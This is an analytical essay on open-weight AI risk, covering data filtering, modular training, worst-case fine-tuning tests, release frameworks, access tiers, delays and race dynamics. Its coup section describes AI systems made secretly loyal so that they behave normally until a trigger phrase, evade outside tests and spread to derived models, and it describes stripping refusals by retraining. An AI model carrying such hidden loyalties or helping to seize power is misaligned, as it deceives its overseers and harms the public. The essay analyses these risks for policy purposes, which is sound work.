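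O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with a public set of multiple-choice questions on facts that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest of the four answers would get 46 percent of the original questions right. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder format in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format. Filtering did not noticeably lower their scores on general knowledge and common sense.

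O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text, over ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Retraining on harmless Wikipedia articles, similar to what a business might do with its own documents, quickly weakened the added safeguards but did not affect the filtered models.

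10,000 steps of retraining is not much in absolute terms, as O'Brien and colleagues admit, and anyone who can do that much can probably do more. They think good training material would be harder to get than the extra retraining. The harmless questions and texts they used had cost other researchers over 200,000 dollars to produce, and dangerous material would take rarer expertise. Filtering should therefore hold back amateurs much better than a state laboratory with its own specialists.

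Filtering also limits only what a model knows. A filtered model can still reason about dangerous information that somebody gives it, and no combination of defences in the study withstood every attack. Filtering also doesn't seem to prevent bad behaviour that requires no special knowledge. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into behaving badly. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts, whereas a model can be rude without being trained on rude text. Their models were small and deliberately undertrained, so the experiment can't rule out that a model the size of Kimi K3 could work out some of the missing facts from related subjects.

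Filtering is most likely to hinder scientists who work on vaccines and infectious disease, because they need much of the virology it removes. They can give the model the relevant papers themselves, which is slower but may be good enough. If another developer publishes an equally capable model without filtering it, anyone looking for dangerous biology will use that one, and the filtered model will neither add to the danger nor reduce it.

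### Modular training

A developer could serve vaccine researchers by training two models, a filtered one for the public and a complete one for vetted laboratories. But each version would need its own training run, which is very expensive for a frontier model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic and the software company AE Studio, introduces a way to get several versions from one run. The method is called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules.

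GRAM gives each layer of the network a small module for every sensitive subject. Training on general text adjusts the large shared part of the network, called the core. When the model trains on a virology paper, the core and the virology modules predict the text together, and training always adjusts the modules but adjusts the core only some of the time. Knowledge specific to virology therefore collects mostly in the modules. The developer can delete them before publishing the weights and keep the complete model on its own servers for approved users.

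Roland and colleagues measure what remains after deletion with a compute ratio. They find the point in an ordinary model's training at which it predicted virology text as well as the reduced model does, and divide it by the full length of training:

compute ratio = training steps the ordinary model needed to match the reduced model / all its training steps.

Ideally the ratio would be 1 for subjects the developer wants to keep and 0 for those it wants to remove. In a trial with children's stories, where four topics stood in for sensitive subjects, GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics it kept and separately filtered models scored 0.96. On one removed topic, stories about deadlines, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering 0.65. The team then trained models with 800 million parameters on real papers about virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, along with code in Lisp, a rare programming language. GRAM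 again roughly matched filtering and used a fifth of the computing, because one training run replaced five. A developer can also switch any of the four modules on or off, so a single run yields 16 versions of the model.

GRAM did better than filtering when the labels were incomplete, as they would be in any real collection of web text. With only half the data labelled, the average ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. Filtering leaves unlabelled virology papers in the training data as general text. When GRAM is used, much of what the model learns from them seems to be absorbed by the virology module.

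A ratio of 0.60 is still far from ignorance, since it matches an ordinary model three fifths of the way through its training. Roland and colleagues point out that much of predicting any text is general skill with language, and that the removal became more thorough as their models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They used about half a million tokens in their attempts to restore deleted knowledge, while O'Brien and colleagues used 600 times as many. They tested the models on predicting text instead of on dangerous tasks, and did not study the effect of later training the model to follow instructions. Amodei's July post for Anthropic mentions the research as a possible way to make open-weight models safer, but it is too early to rely on it for releasing a frontier model.

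Modular training is no better than filtering at stopping people from using another developer's model. But it reduces the revenue a developer loses by being cautious, because the developer can remove the virology module from its public weights and still sell the complete model to hospitals and drug companies. A company might do this even if its competitors remove nothing.

### Tencent's Hy4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

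Roland and colleagues warn that no method can cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a useful one if the two overlap heavily. Cybersecurity is a hard case because defenders and attackers both start by finding flaws. Ding and Anderson report that two Chinese developers have tried to separate the abilities anyway, with Tencent reducing the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026 and Moonshot taking a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that month that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would reach the point where they could do real harm.

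How long such a reduction lasts depends on how the developer achieved it. If Moonshot left hacking material out of the training data, O'Brien and colleagues' results give some reason to expect the reduction to last, though they studied biology rather than hacking. If Moonshot only trained the finished model to refuse, users could undo that training cheaply. Ding and Anderson do not describe either company's method or give test results. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing offensive material from training is a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but that "it's not perfect".

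The new models are reportedly better at defensive work. That is plausible for writing fixes or reading server logs, but a security team often also needs to know whether an attacker could exploit a flaw, and a model with weak offensive skills may not be able to tell. If developers remove too much offensive skill, open models could fail defenders as closed ones failed Hugging Face's staff in July.

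Attackers can choose other models. The original K3 is still available, and Ding and Anderson do not name DeepSeek, whose model Vapor Panda used in its attacks, among the companies that have made cuts. Attackers who stay with older models will fall behind as defences improve, so the cuts could matter more over time if most developers of strong open models make them.

### Testing what others could make of a model

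A developer also needs to know whether its protections are enough. Safety tests usually measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, which reveals little about an open-weight model because users may remove the refusals within a week of release. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its staff built and tested the most dangerous version of the model they could, as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not train such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and kept the resulting weights private.

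OpenAI classes a model's ability in biology as "High" if the model could give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It had judged its closed model o3 to be below that level, so o3 was the main point of comparison. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of the open model DeepSeek-R1. The extra training in hacking hardly helped, and the model completed none of the simulated network intrusions without hints from the testers. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological abilities available in open models but would not substantially advance them. OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because of that conclusion.

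They did not retrain the rival open models in the same way, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. But an attacker with better data or tools might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. They also found that OpenAI's partial filtering had made little visible difference. OpenAI had used only about half the usual amount of several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did as well in biology as a comparable closed model trained without that reduction. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly every relevant document, and the contrast suggests that reducing the data is a poor substitute for removing it.

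OpenAI invited outsiders to check its method. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR was satisfied with OpenAI's response to five of the six recommendations it considered most urgent. The sixth was to publish clear criteria for classing a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds for biology but did not disclose them, so outsiders cannot tell what result would have stopped the release. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and could propose only what OpenAI could do in 14 business days. Nobody asked it to consider a better-funded organisation, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then publishes its own version.

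Worst-case testing helps prevent developers from unknowingly releasing a dangerous model. It takes the developer time and money, but users lose nothing unless the results lead the developer to withhold the model. Whether a model passes depends on what other developers have published, though, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Wallace and colleagues therefore want developers to consider a model's absolute danger as well as its marginal risk, in case many small steps bring open models to the High level.

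Open models may already have reached that level. In July 2025, shortly before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI began treating its closed ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, as a precaution. If open models trail by four to eight months in biology too, they reached that level between November 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI's reassuring result for gpt-oss therefore can't be assumed to hold for the open models of late 2026. A developer that tests one of those models may have to decide what to do about a bad result.

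### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Tse and colleagues offer a procedure for that decision. They ask developers to judge a release on four dimensions together.

| Dimension | What the developer considers | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people run the model, and under what rules | People can run it anywhere, out of the developer's sight |
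| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm | Everyone gets access at once, from casual users to well-funded teams |
| Enabling capability | What the model makes possible | The developer has to count what a skilled team could get out of it by retraining |
| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand and recover from harm | Defenders can run and adapt the model too |

A model is too dangerous to publish when its abilities, its likely users and the conditions of its use create more risk than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues recommend stricter margins for open weights, so an ability that a company could safely offer through a monitored service may be too dangerous to release for public download. They also advise developers not to be reassured that few people can retrain a large model, because one professional team can remove the safeguards and repost the result for everyone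 else.

The assessment puts a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer publishes the weights, but only if the harm would remain acceptable even after others strip the model's safeguards or retrain it for misuse. In the yellow zone, the developer limits or staggers access, for instance by admitting vetted researchers first or by offering the model through an API while it studies whether to publish the weights. In the red zone, it suspends the release. A closed developer can sell a yellow-zone model to the public behind identity checks and filters, but an open developer loses those controls once it publishes the weights. The framework's example of the yellow zone is Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3. According to Ding and Anderson, Z.AI also used the time before publication to warn organisations about weaknesses in their systems.

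Counting resilience is sensible because it lets the answer change as defences improve. A model that would be too dangerous today might be acceptable once companies that make DNA to order check what their customers request. But Tse and colleagues do not settle whose resilience should count, which matters because a developer publishes to the whole world at once and countries differ widely in how well they could cope.

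They also give no scores or cut-offs for combining the four dimensions, and call for a "holistic judgment" instead. Two developers could follow the procedure honestly and put the same model in different zones, and a company short of money has a reason to put its model in the green zone. How much users lose depends on where developers draw the lines, since users get yellow-zone models late or only under supervision, and don't get red-zone models at all. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe in *Beyond the Binary* that a company that has barely evaluated a model can release it freely even if another company thinks it too dangerous to publish.

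### Tiers of access

Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, want common standards under which a model becomes more open as its developer demonstrates that it is safe. In arguments about marginal risk, critics usually have to show that a release would add to the harm, but under this proposal a developer could publish an advanced model only with credible evidence that it can control the risks. Current practice is far from this standard. Meta, for example, published the weights of Llama 4, its most advanced series at the time, without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

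Toh and Jain describe what such tiers could look like. Small models for teaching would have public weights. More capable models for research and business would be either open or limited to registered users, depending on how capable the models are. Frontier models would never be downloadable, and vetted organisations would use them through a monitored service. An independent body would rate each system on its capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record. It would then assign the system to the most restrictive tier that any of these ratings indicates, so a company could not get a frontier model into the public tier by calling it educational.

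This would protect against misuse of the strongest models, but it would greatly limit how far open weights could spread power. Universities, small firms and poorer countries could own only weaker models, and would need a regulator's approval to use the best. The policy's effects also depend on how the regulator defines the frontier. If the frontier is a fixed level of ability, even laptop-sized models will eventually become too capable to publish as the technology improves. If it is whatever model is currently best, a dangerous model can be published as soon as a better one appears, even if no one has prepared for the danger.

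Tiers also fail if developers in one large country ignore them, since people elsewhere can download the weights those developers release. Toh and Jain propose an international standards body modelled on the one that maintains the internet's protocols. But engineers follow those protocols because their equipment would not connect otherwise, whereas a developer's model would still work if the developer ignored the tiers.

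### Delaying release

Permanently restricting a dangerous ability may be unrealistic, but delaying its spread still gives society time to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues for making the most of "adaptation buffers", which she considers more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop dangerous abilities from spreading. Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* describes a buffer as the period between the first demonstration of an ability and wide access to it, which society can use to build its defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes the related argument that controlling who has a technology gets harder as more developers can build it, and blocks good uses along with bad ones, so governments should also work on reducing the harm that a widely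 available ability does.

A delay costs users less than the other measures, because they eventually get the full model. Its effect depends on the fastest developer. If developers publish equally capable models *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ months after a closed model first shows an ability, the buffer is the smallest of these numbers:

buffer = min(*t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ).

Suppose one developer could publish after four months but waits until the tenth, and a competitor publishes after six. The six-month wait adds only two months to the buffer, which grows from four months to six, because the competitor's model is already out for the last four months of the wait. If the developer had instead filtered out the dangerous knowledge and published in month four, it would have added the same two months, provided the filtering held, and its users would have had the rest of the model sooner.

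Delaying a release by two months helps only if somebody uses the time. Two months may be enough to fix serious software flaws but not to prepare for an engineered virus, and no company is likely to hold a model back for years while its competitors release theirs. Delay therefore protects better against cyber risks than biological ones. For biology, keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights is more promising, but it requires the cooperation of every developer whose open models are good enough to be dangerous.

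## Does spreading capable AI widely protect against the seizure of power?

Filters, access tiers and delays let a developer or regulator decide who may use a capable model and for what. Some supporters of openness think this authority is more dangerous than the misuse it prevents, because the people who hold it could use AI to take control of a country. Their opponents fear some abilities are too destructive to give to everyone. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, finds that work on open models includes this disagreement about central control but still lacks technical answers to it.

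### The case for giving everyone the full model

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to a proposal that governments set safety standards for frontier models and perhaps license their development. Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, argues that a capable model is a general-purpose device, like a computer or a pen, and that nobody can guarantee such a device will never do harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee therefore has to keep the full model from the public and let people use only a narrow service built on it. The developer's staff can still fine-tune the full model, study its inner workings and use it to build a better one, so their advantage over everyone else grows.

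Anyone who wants power then has a strong reason to get the full model. Howard expects some people to steal it or bribe an employee, some to spend the roughly $100 million that training one cost in 2023, and others to seek jobs at the companies or on the licensing board. Large companies, governments and organised criminals would end up with technology that the law-abiding public lacked. He warns that differences in power this large have historically ended in violence. He argues that most people would use full models "to create, and to protect", and he would rather regulate harmful uses, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and secure places such as chemical laboratories.

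Brooks (2025) makes a similar case in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* and warns of "digital feudalism", in which people depend on services they cannot inspect, adapt or control. Brooks and Howard are right that a company selling access keeps more power than its customers get. Howard's trust in the majority is harder to accept, because a well-meaning majority offers little protection if one attacker can do serious damage alone.

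Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a more selective programme in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He calls it d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Buterin wants inventors to speed up technologies that make people harder to attack, such as air filtration, vaccines and secure software. People who can protect themselves depend less on a powerful protector, who might turn on them. The programme resembles differential technological development, which Bostrom describes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) as slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first. Buterin also demands that no central authority control the protection.

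Buterin's programme of defensive, decentralised development doesn't justify every open release. Unlike an air filter, which can only protect, a capable language model can help attackers as well as defenders. A supporter of the programme could welcome an open model that finds and fixes software flaws and still oppose one that designs viruses.

### How a small group could use AI to take power

Seizing a country by force has always required many people to cooperate. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, but elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament building and the attempt collapsed within three days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, researchers at Forethought, argue that advanced AI could let a head of state, a military commander or the head of an AI company seize power without that cooperation.

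If AI systems did the work of soldiers, police and officials, whoever controlled them would no longer need people who might refuse an order. Someone involved in training the systems could also make them secretly loyal, so that they behaved normally until it was time to obey that person instead of the law. If only a few people had access to the best models, they could plan, develop weapons and break into computers better than anyone else.

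Open weights help most when the danger is that one group alone has access to capable AI. If a model close to the best is public, a parliament, a court or an opposition party can use it to secure its own computers, analyse a suspicious order or plan a response, and nobody can cut off its access. But a release closes the gap only with models that outsiders know about. A company may keep a stronger model for its own research, and its lead could grow if that model speeds up work on the next one. People trying to seize power would probably also have far more computing capacity than those resisting them.

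In his July 2026 post for Anthropic, Amodei says he worries most that an authoritarian government will build models stronger than America's and use them for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. Since the government could keep such a model secret, he considers open release irrelevant to this threat and would rather deny these governments the chips for training. Open models elsewhere might help dissidents or foreign defenders a little, but they wouldn't take the secret model away from the government. They might even help the government, which could start from published weights and do only the last part of the training in secret.

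Open weights let outsiders check a model for hidden loyalties, though their tests could miss a loyalty that appears only when the model sees a particular phrase. Checking the published model also doesn't show what a ministry runs, because an official could download a clean copy and train a loyalty into it. If the developer planted a loyalty before release, it could spread to other models built on the original.

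Open weights don't stop a leader from replacing people who could refuse orders with AI, and they may make it easier. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the US government can run gpt-oss on classified computers with no outside connection, without dealing with OpenAI or negotiating a usage policy. A company that runs a closed model can object to an order, insist on contract terms or go to court. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, even when the developer's own executives ask, but a government that has the weights can retrain the model to comply.

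A closed developer's ability to refuse is an uncomfortable safeguard, though, because it gives unelected executives a veto over even a legitimate government, and those executives could themselves be planning a coup. Konwinski says of the leaders of today's laboratories that "good intentions are not a governance system", and that applies whether they are refusing a government or a competitor.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

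Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In his thought experiment, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not keep the method secret for long or remove all glass and metal from the world, and Bostrom expects that people would destroy many cities. He thinks we were lucky that nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make.

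Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. He defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global output for over a decade. The world is exposed because states cannot reliably stop individuals from preparing an attack, countries cannot reliably solve shared problems, and people's motives vary widely. Some people, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. He finds it plausible that they make up more than one in a million people, or over 8,000 worldwide. Bostrom doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

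An open-weight model would create this kind of vulnerability if it let an ordinary person make a pandemic virus from materials that are easy to buy. There was no sign in the 2026 laboratory trial with novices that mid-2025 models could do this, but if a later open-weight model can, its developer cannot withdraw it after release.

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from such technologies by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows how many attackers a catastrophe would take, so he spreads his uncertainty evenly over several powers of ten. Halving a number moves it by 0.3 of a power of ten, which is about 10 percent of a range spanning three powers of ten and 5 percent of a range spanning six. If the same reasoning applies to people who hold a dangerous model, making the download somewhat inconvenient would achieve little, while restricting the model to a few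 dozen organisations could achieve much more.

Bostrom describes a remedy for the worst cases that Howard fears. Bostrom imagines a state in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software watches the recordings for signs of an attack, and officers intervene. He calculates that at 140 dollars per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 percent of world output. He acknowledges serious objections to such surveillance but barely discusses them in the paper. A leader who controlled the system could find every opponent before they organised, so monitoring meant to stop lone attackers would also make a coup easier to carry out and harder to reverse.

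Bostrom also suggests narrower measures. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. Closed AI developers similarly sell access to their models without handing over the models themselves. This arrangement concentrates much less power when companies sell DNA synthesis than when they sell access to a model that can do most kinds of office work.

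### What happens as the number of holders grows

Suppose that *n* people or organisations hold a dangerous model, and that each independently has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe over some period. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.999^*n*,

which is about 10 percent for 100 holders and 63 percent for 1,000. One holder alone has a 0.1 percent chance on the same assumption, but the assumption may not suit a sole holder, who has nobody to fear. Someone who prefers 100 holders to one has to believe that a sole holder would be about a hundred times as dangerous as each of the hundred. That is possible if the sole holder is a would-be dictator, and much less likely if it is a company under close supervision by courts and auditors.

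The formula also assumes that nobody interferes. Suppose that each of the other holders has a 1 percent chance of noticing and blocking any given attempt. An attempt then succeeds only if all the others fail to stop it, so the chance of catastrophe becomes

1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.99^(*n* − 1))^*n*.

The last column of the table assumes that one attempt in ten is impossible to stop, however many people try.

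| Holders | Nobody can stop an attempt | Each other holder has a 1% chance of stopping it | As before, but 1 attempt in 10 is unstoppable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.6% | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.004% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | almost 0 | 63% |

If holders of capable AI can stop one another from seizing power, the danger of a seizure grows until there are about a hundred holders and then nearly disappears. Supporters of wide access hope the world works this way. But if even a small share of attempts is unstoppable, the danger returns as the number of holders keeps growing.

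Whether spreading AI makes people safer depends on the threat. A coup takes time, and the plotters have to keep control of the country afterwards, so other people with capable AI have many chances to resist. An engineered virus may already have spread by the time anyone notices it, and evidence suggests that attackers have the advantage in biology. Wide access is a more plausible protection against coups than against pandemics, but releasing a model's weights affects both risks.

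The holders are unlikely to be independent. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications rest on a few open models, one flaw can make them all fail together. Suppose everyone runs the same model, with a 0.1 percent chance of containing a disastrous defect. The chance of disaster from that defect is 0.1 percent whether there are ten copies or ten thousand, so the first formula would greatly overstate it. But the defect would affect every holder at once, including those who were supposed to step in.

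Rivalry can instead raise the risk. A holder of capable AI who expects to be attacked may attack first, so each new holder could make the existing ones more dangerous. Public release also gives the AI to people whom any supplier would have turned away, and their chance of causing harm may be far above 0.1 percent.

Holders who could stop an attack may not try. Watching for other people's attacks costs money and benefits everybody, so each holder has a reason to leave it to someone else. If only 50 of the 1,000 holders keep watch, an attempt succeeds with probability 0.99^50, or about 60 percent, and the total chance of catastrophe rises from 0.004 percent to about 45 percent. Giving people a model does little for their common defence unless some of them have the money and the duty to use it to stop attacks.

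### Competing closed developers

If several companies can build the best AI, none of them has exclusive access to it, even if they all keep their weights closed. With five holders, the first formula gives a risk of 0.5 percent. Governments could also buy from more than one supplier. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend this for armed forces, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's model would not reach every system.

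The protection fails if the companies collude or one of them gets far ahead. It is also weak against a head of state when all the companies are in one country. The Commerce Department's 2026 order took two of Anthropic's models offline, and a president planning a coup could threaten every American developer in the same way. Customers in other countries would have even less influence over the outcome.

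Howard has since suggested a way to stop a leading laboratory from extending its lead. In a 2026 post that Willison reproduces on his weblog, he proposes that the laboratory with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for frontier AI research but let everyone else do so. Howard claims that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing, but a rival could use the best model to build a better one. More likely, the leading laboratories would stay closer together, which would help keep any of them from dominating. The plan would require only that others have access to the model, so the leader could keep its weights private. But the leader would have to give up its most valuable advantage, and outsiders would need some way to check what its researchers were doing.

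### Public institutions with their own compute

Konwinski's proposed research commons would put some frontier-scale compute outside the companies. He argues that safety depends on correcting errors, which requires many capable researchers who can examine and challenge the work. To help defend against a coup, such an institution would need enough chips and skilled staff to test models for hidden loyalties and to advise a parliament that otherwise relies on what the companies and the executive tell it. It would not need to match the largest laboratories' budgets to do this.

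If a president can appoint the director of a public compute institution and redirect its chips, the institution strengthens the person best placed to stage a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar advise governments not to merge AI development into one central project unless other dangers make it necessary. A group of universities with long-term funding, or an institution run jointly by several countries, would be harder for one person to capture. Either would also be slower to reach decisions, and its members might disagree when they needed to act.

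### Access rights under law

A law could instead require closed developers to serve qualified users on equal terms and to let independent auditors examine the weights on the developer's premises. The European Union's Digital Services Act similarly requires very large online platforms to give approved researchers certain data. Such access rights would answer Konwinski's complaint that a few companies decide who may work at the frontier, and would keep the filters and monitoring that protect against misuse.

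But a legal right to use somebody else's computers lasts only as long as courts can enforce it, and people who seize power may ignore the courts or close them. A downloaded model would keep working. Lawmakers could provide some of that security by requiring developers to deposit copies of their weights with a few institutions in different countries, which could run the model if the developer or its government cut off access. In the simple model, ten such holders would carry a risk of about 1 percent. Each institution would need its own chips, and each copy would be another target for thieves.

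Controls built into chips could help enforce such agreements. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests checking compliance through the concentrated chip industry, provided that several countries oversee the system and outsiders can audit it. Otherwise, whoever ran the controls could use them to spy on researchers, hold back commercial rivals or deny computing capacity to political opponents. The paper therefore recommends open standards for verification, so that no single company or country controls the checks.

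In a January 2025 sequel to his essay, Buterin described a design meant to prevent such favouritism. Large AI chips would run only while they received weekly approval from three international bodies. Each approval would cover all the chips or none, so nobody could use the system to switch off only a rival's machines. The design would still depend on every major chipmaker including the mechanism, and a government that makes its own chips could leave the mechanism out of the ones it gives its army.

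## Why would a race between states lead to open-weight models?

Access tiers, delays and controls on chips can work only if governments and developers can still choose whether capable weights become public. People who call open weights inevitable say there is no such choice, usually because the United States and China are racing to build the best AI and neither can risk stopping. But a state can race just as hard in secret, so they also need to explain why anyone would publish the weights.

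### Three meanings of "inevitable"

Someone who calls capable open-weight models inevitable may be making any of these claims:

- Somebody will build very capable models.
- Somebody will publish weights comparable to those of the best closed models.
- Nobody's choice can change when this happens, or how.

Heavy government and company spending on AI is good evidence that somebody will build very capable models, but not that anybody will publish them. The United States and the Soviet Union competed intensely over nuclear weapons, and both tried to keep their designs secret. Similarly, Björkegren recounts that from GPT-3 onwards, OpenAI and much of the industry kept their weights closed and their training procedures secret while they continued to compete.

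Even if somebody is bound to publish comparable weights eventually, people may still be able to affect the date. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats the arrival of a substitute for a withheld model as an event with a certain rate per year. Theft, distillation, independent development and a rival's release each add to the rate. If the total rate is λ per year, the chance that a substitute has arrived after *t* years is

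1 − e^(−λ*t*),

and the average wait is 1/λ years.

Suppose each of five developers publishes comparable weights at a rate of 0.2 per year. Their combined rate is 1 per year, so the average wait is 12 months, and the chance that at least one publishes within ten years is over 99.99 percent. If two of the five decide never to publish, the combined rate falls to 0.6. Publication within ten years is still 99.8 percent likely, but the average wait grows by eight months, to 20 months.

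The calculation assumes that the developers act independently and that their rates stay constant. A new law or a shortage of money could stop all of them at once, and then publication would no longer be close to certain.

The wait for a substitute also differs between groups. With the illustrative rates in Commey's model, well-resourced attackers wait about 1.05 years on average, while scattered defenders, who have fewer ways to obtain one, wait about 1.43 years. Developers can also affect how a model is published. Z.AI, for example, released GLM-5.3 in stages.

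### Why rivals keep building

The prisoner's dilemma is a standard explanation of why two states might race even if both would prefer that neither did. In the table, each state either holds back from building more powerful AI or races to build it. The first number in each cell is state A's payoff and the second is state B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
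| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. B faces the same payoffs, so each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Both race and get 1, when they could each have had 3. An agreement to hold back would not last without some outside penalty, because each state would gain by breaking it.

The stag hunt takes its name from a story in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave to catch a hare alone. The payoffs below are the same as before except that the 3s and 4s are swapped.

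| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to hold back, A now does best by holding back too, so neither state gains by breaking an agreement that the other keeps. But if A expects B to race, A does better by racing, so a race can also be stable. If *p* is the probability A gives to B's holding back, A expects 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. In a stag hunt, inspections can sustain an agreement just by making each side confident enough that the other will hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing even if it is certain the other will hold back, so an agreement needs penalties or future dealings that a cheat would lose. A penalty of 2 points for racing while the other side holds back would turn the first game into a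 stag hunt.

Whether two states face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on what their leaders think they would gain by racing alone. A government that expects a decisive military advantage from racing alone will rank that outcome highest, as in the prisoner's dilemma. One that thinks rushed work could produce a system nobody controls may prefer that both sides hold back, as in a stag hunt. Even in a stag hunt, leaders can start a race just by misjudging how their rivals see the situation.

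Both games help explain why states might keep building, but neither explains why they would publish what they build. A state in either game can race and still keep everything to itself.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a race affects how careful competitors are about safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

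A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same level of safety and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth *se* to the team, so the cut brings a gain of ε*se*/μ. But if the team would have won anyway, it has made a disaster more likely for nothing, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

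*se*/μ = 1/*n*, or *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. If there are two teams and their enmity is halved, both take full precautions and the risk disappears. A higher μ also reduces the risk, because skill matters more and teams gain less by skipping precautions.

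Armstrong and colleagues compare this case with one in which each team knows only its own skill and one in which everyone's skill is public. The table shows the chance of disaster that their formulas give for two teams.

| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum skill (μ) | No team knows any skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone's skill is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
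| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, teams are safest when they know nobody's skill, including their own. When skill is public, the leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead over the runner-up allows, so it takes large risks when that lead is narrow. When teams know only their own skill, the weak ones take large risks. With full enmity, public knowledge is at least as dangerous as private knowledge. But in the last row, where enmity is low and skill counts for little, teams are safer if they know each other's skill than if each knows only its own.

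In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to complete ignorance because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the task was. Public benchmarks have since made it much easier to compare rivals, and published weights make it easier still because rivals can run the model themselves.

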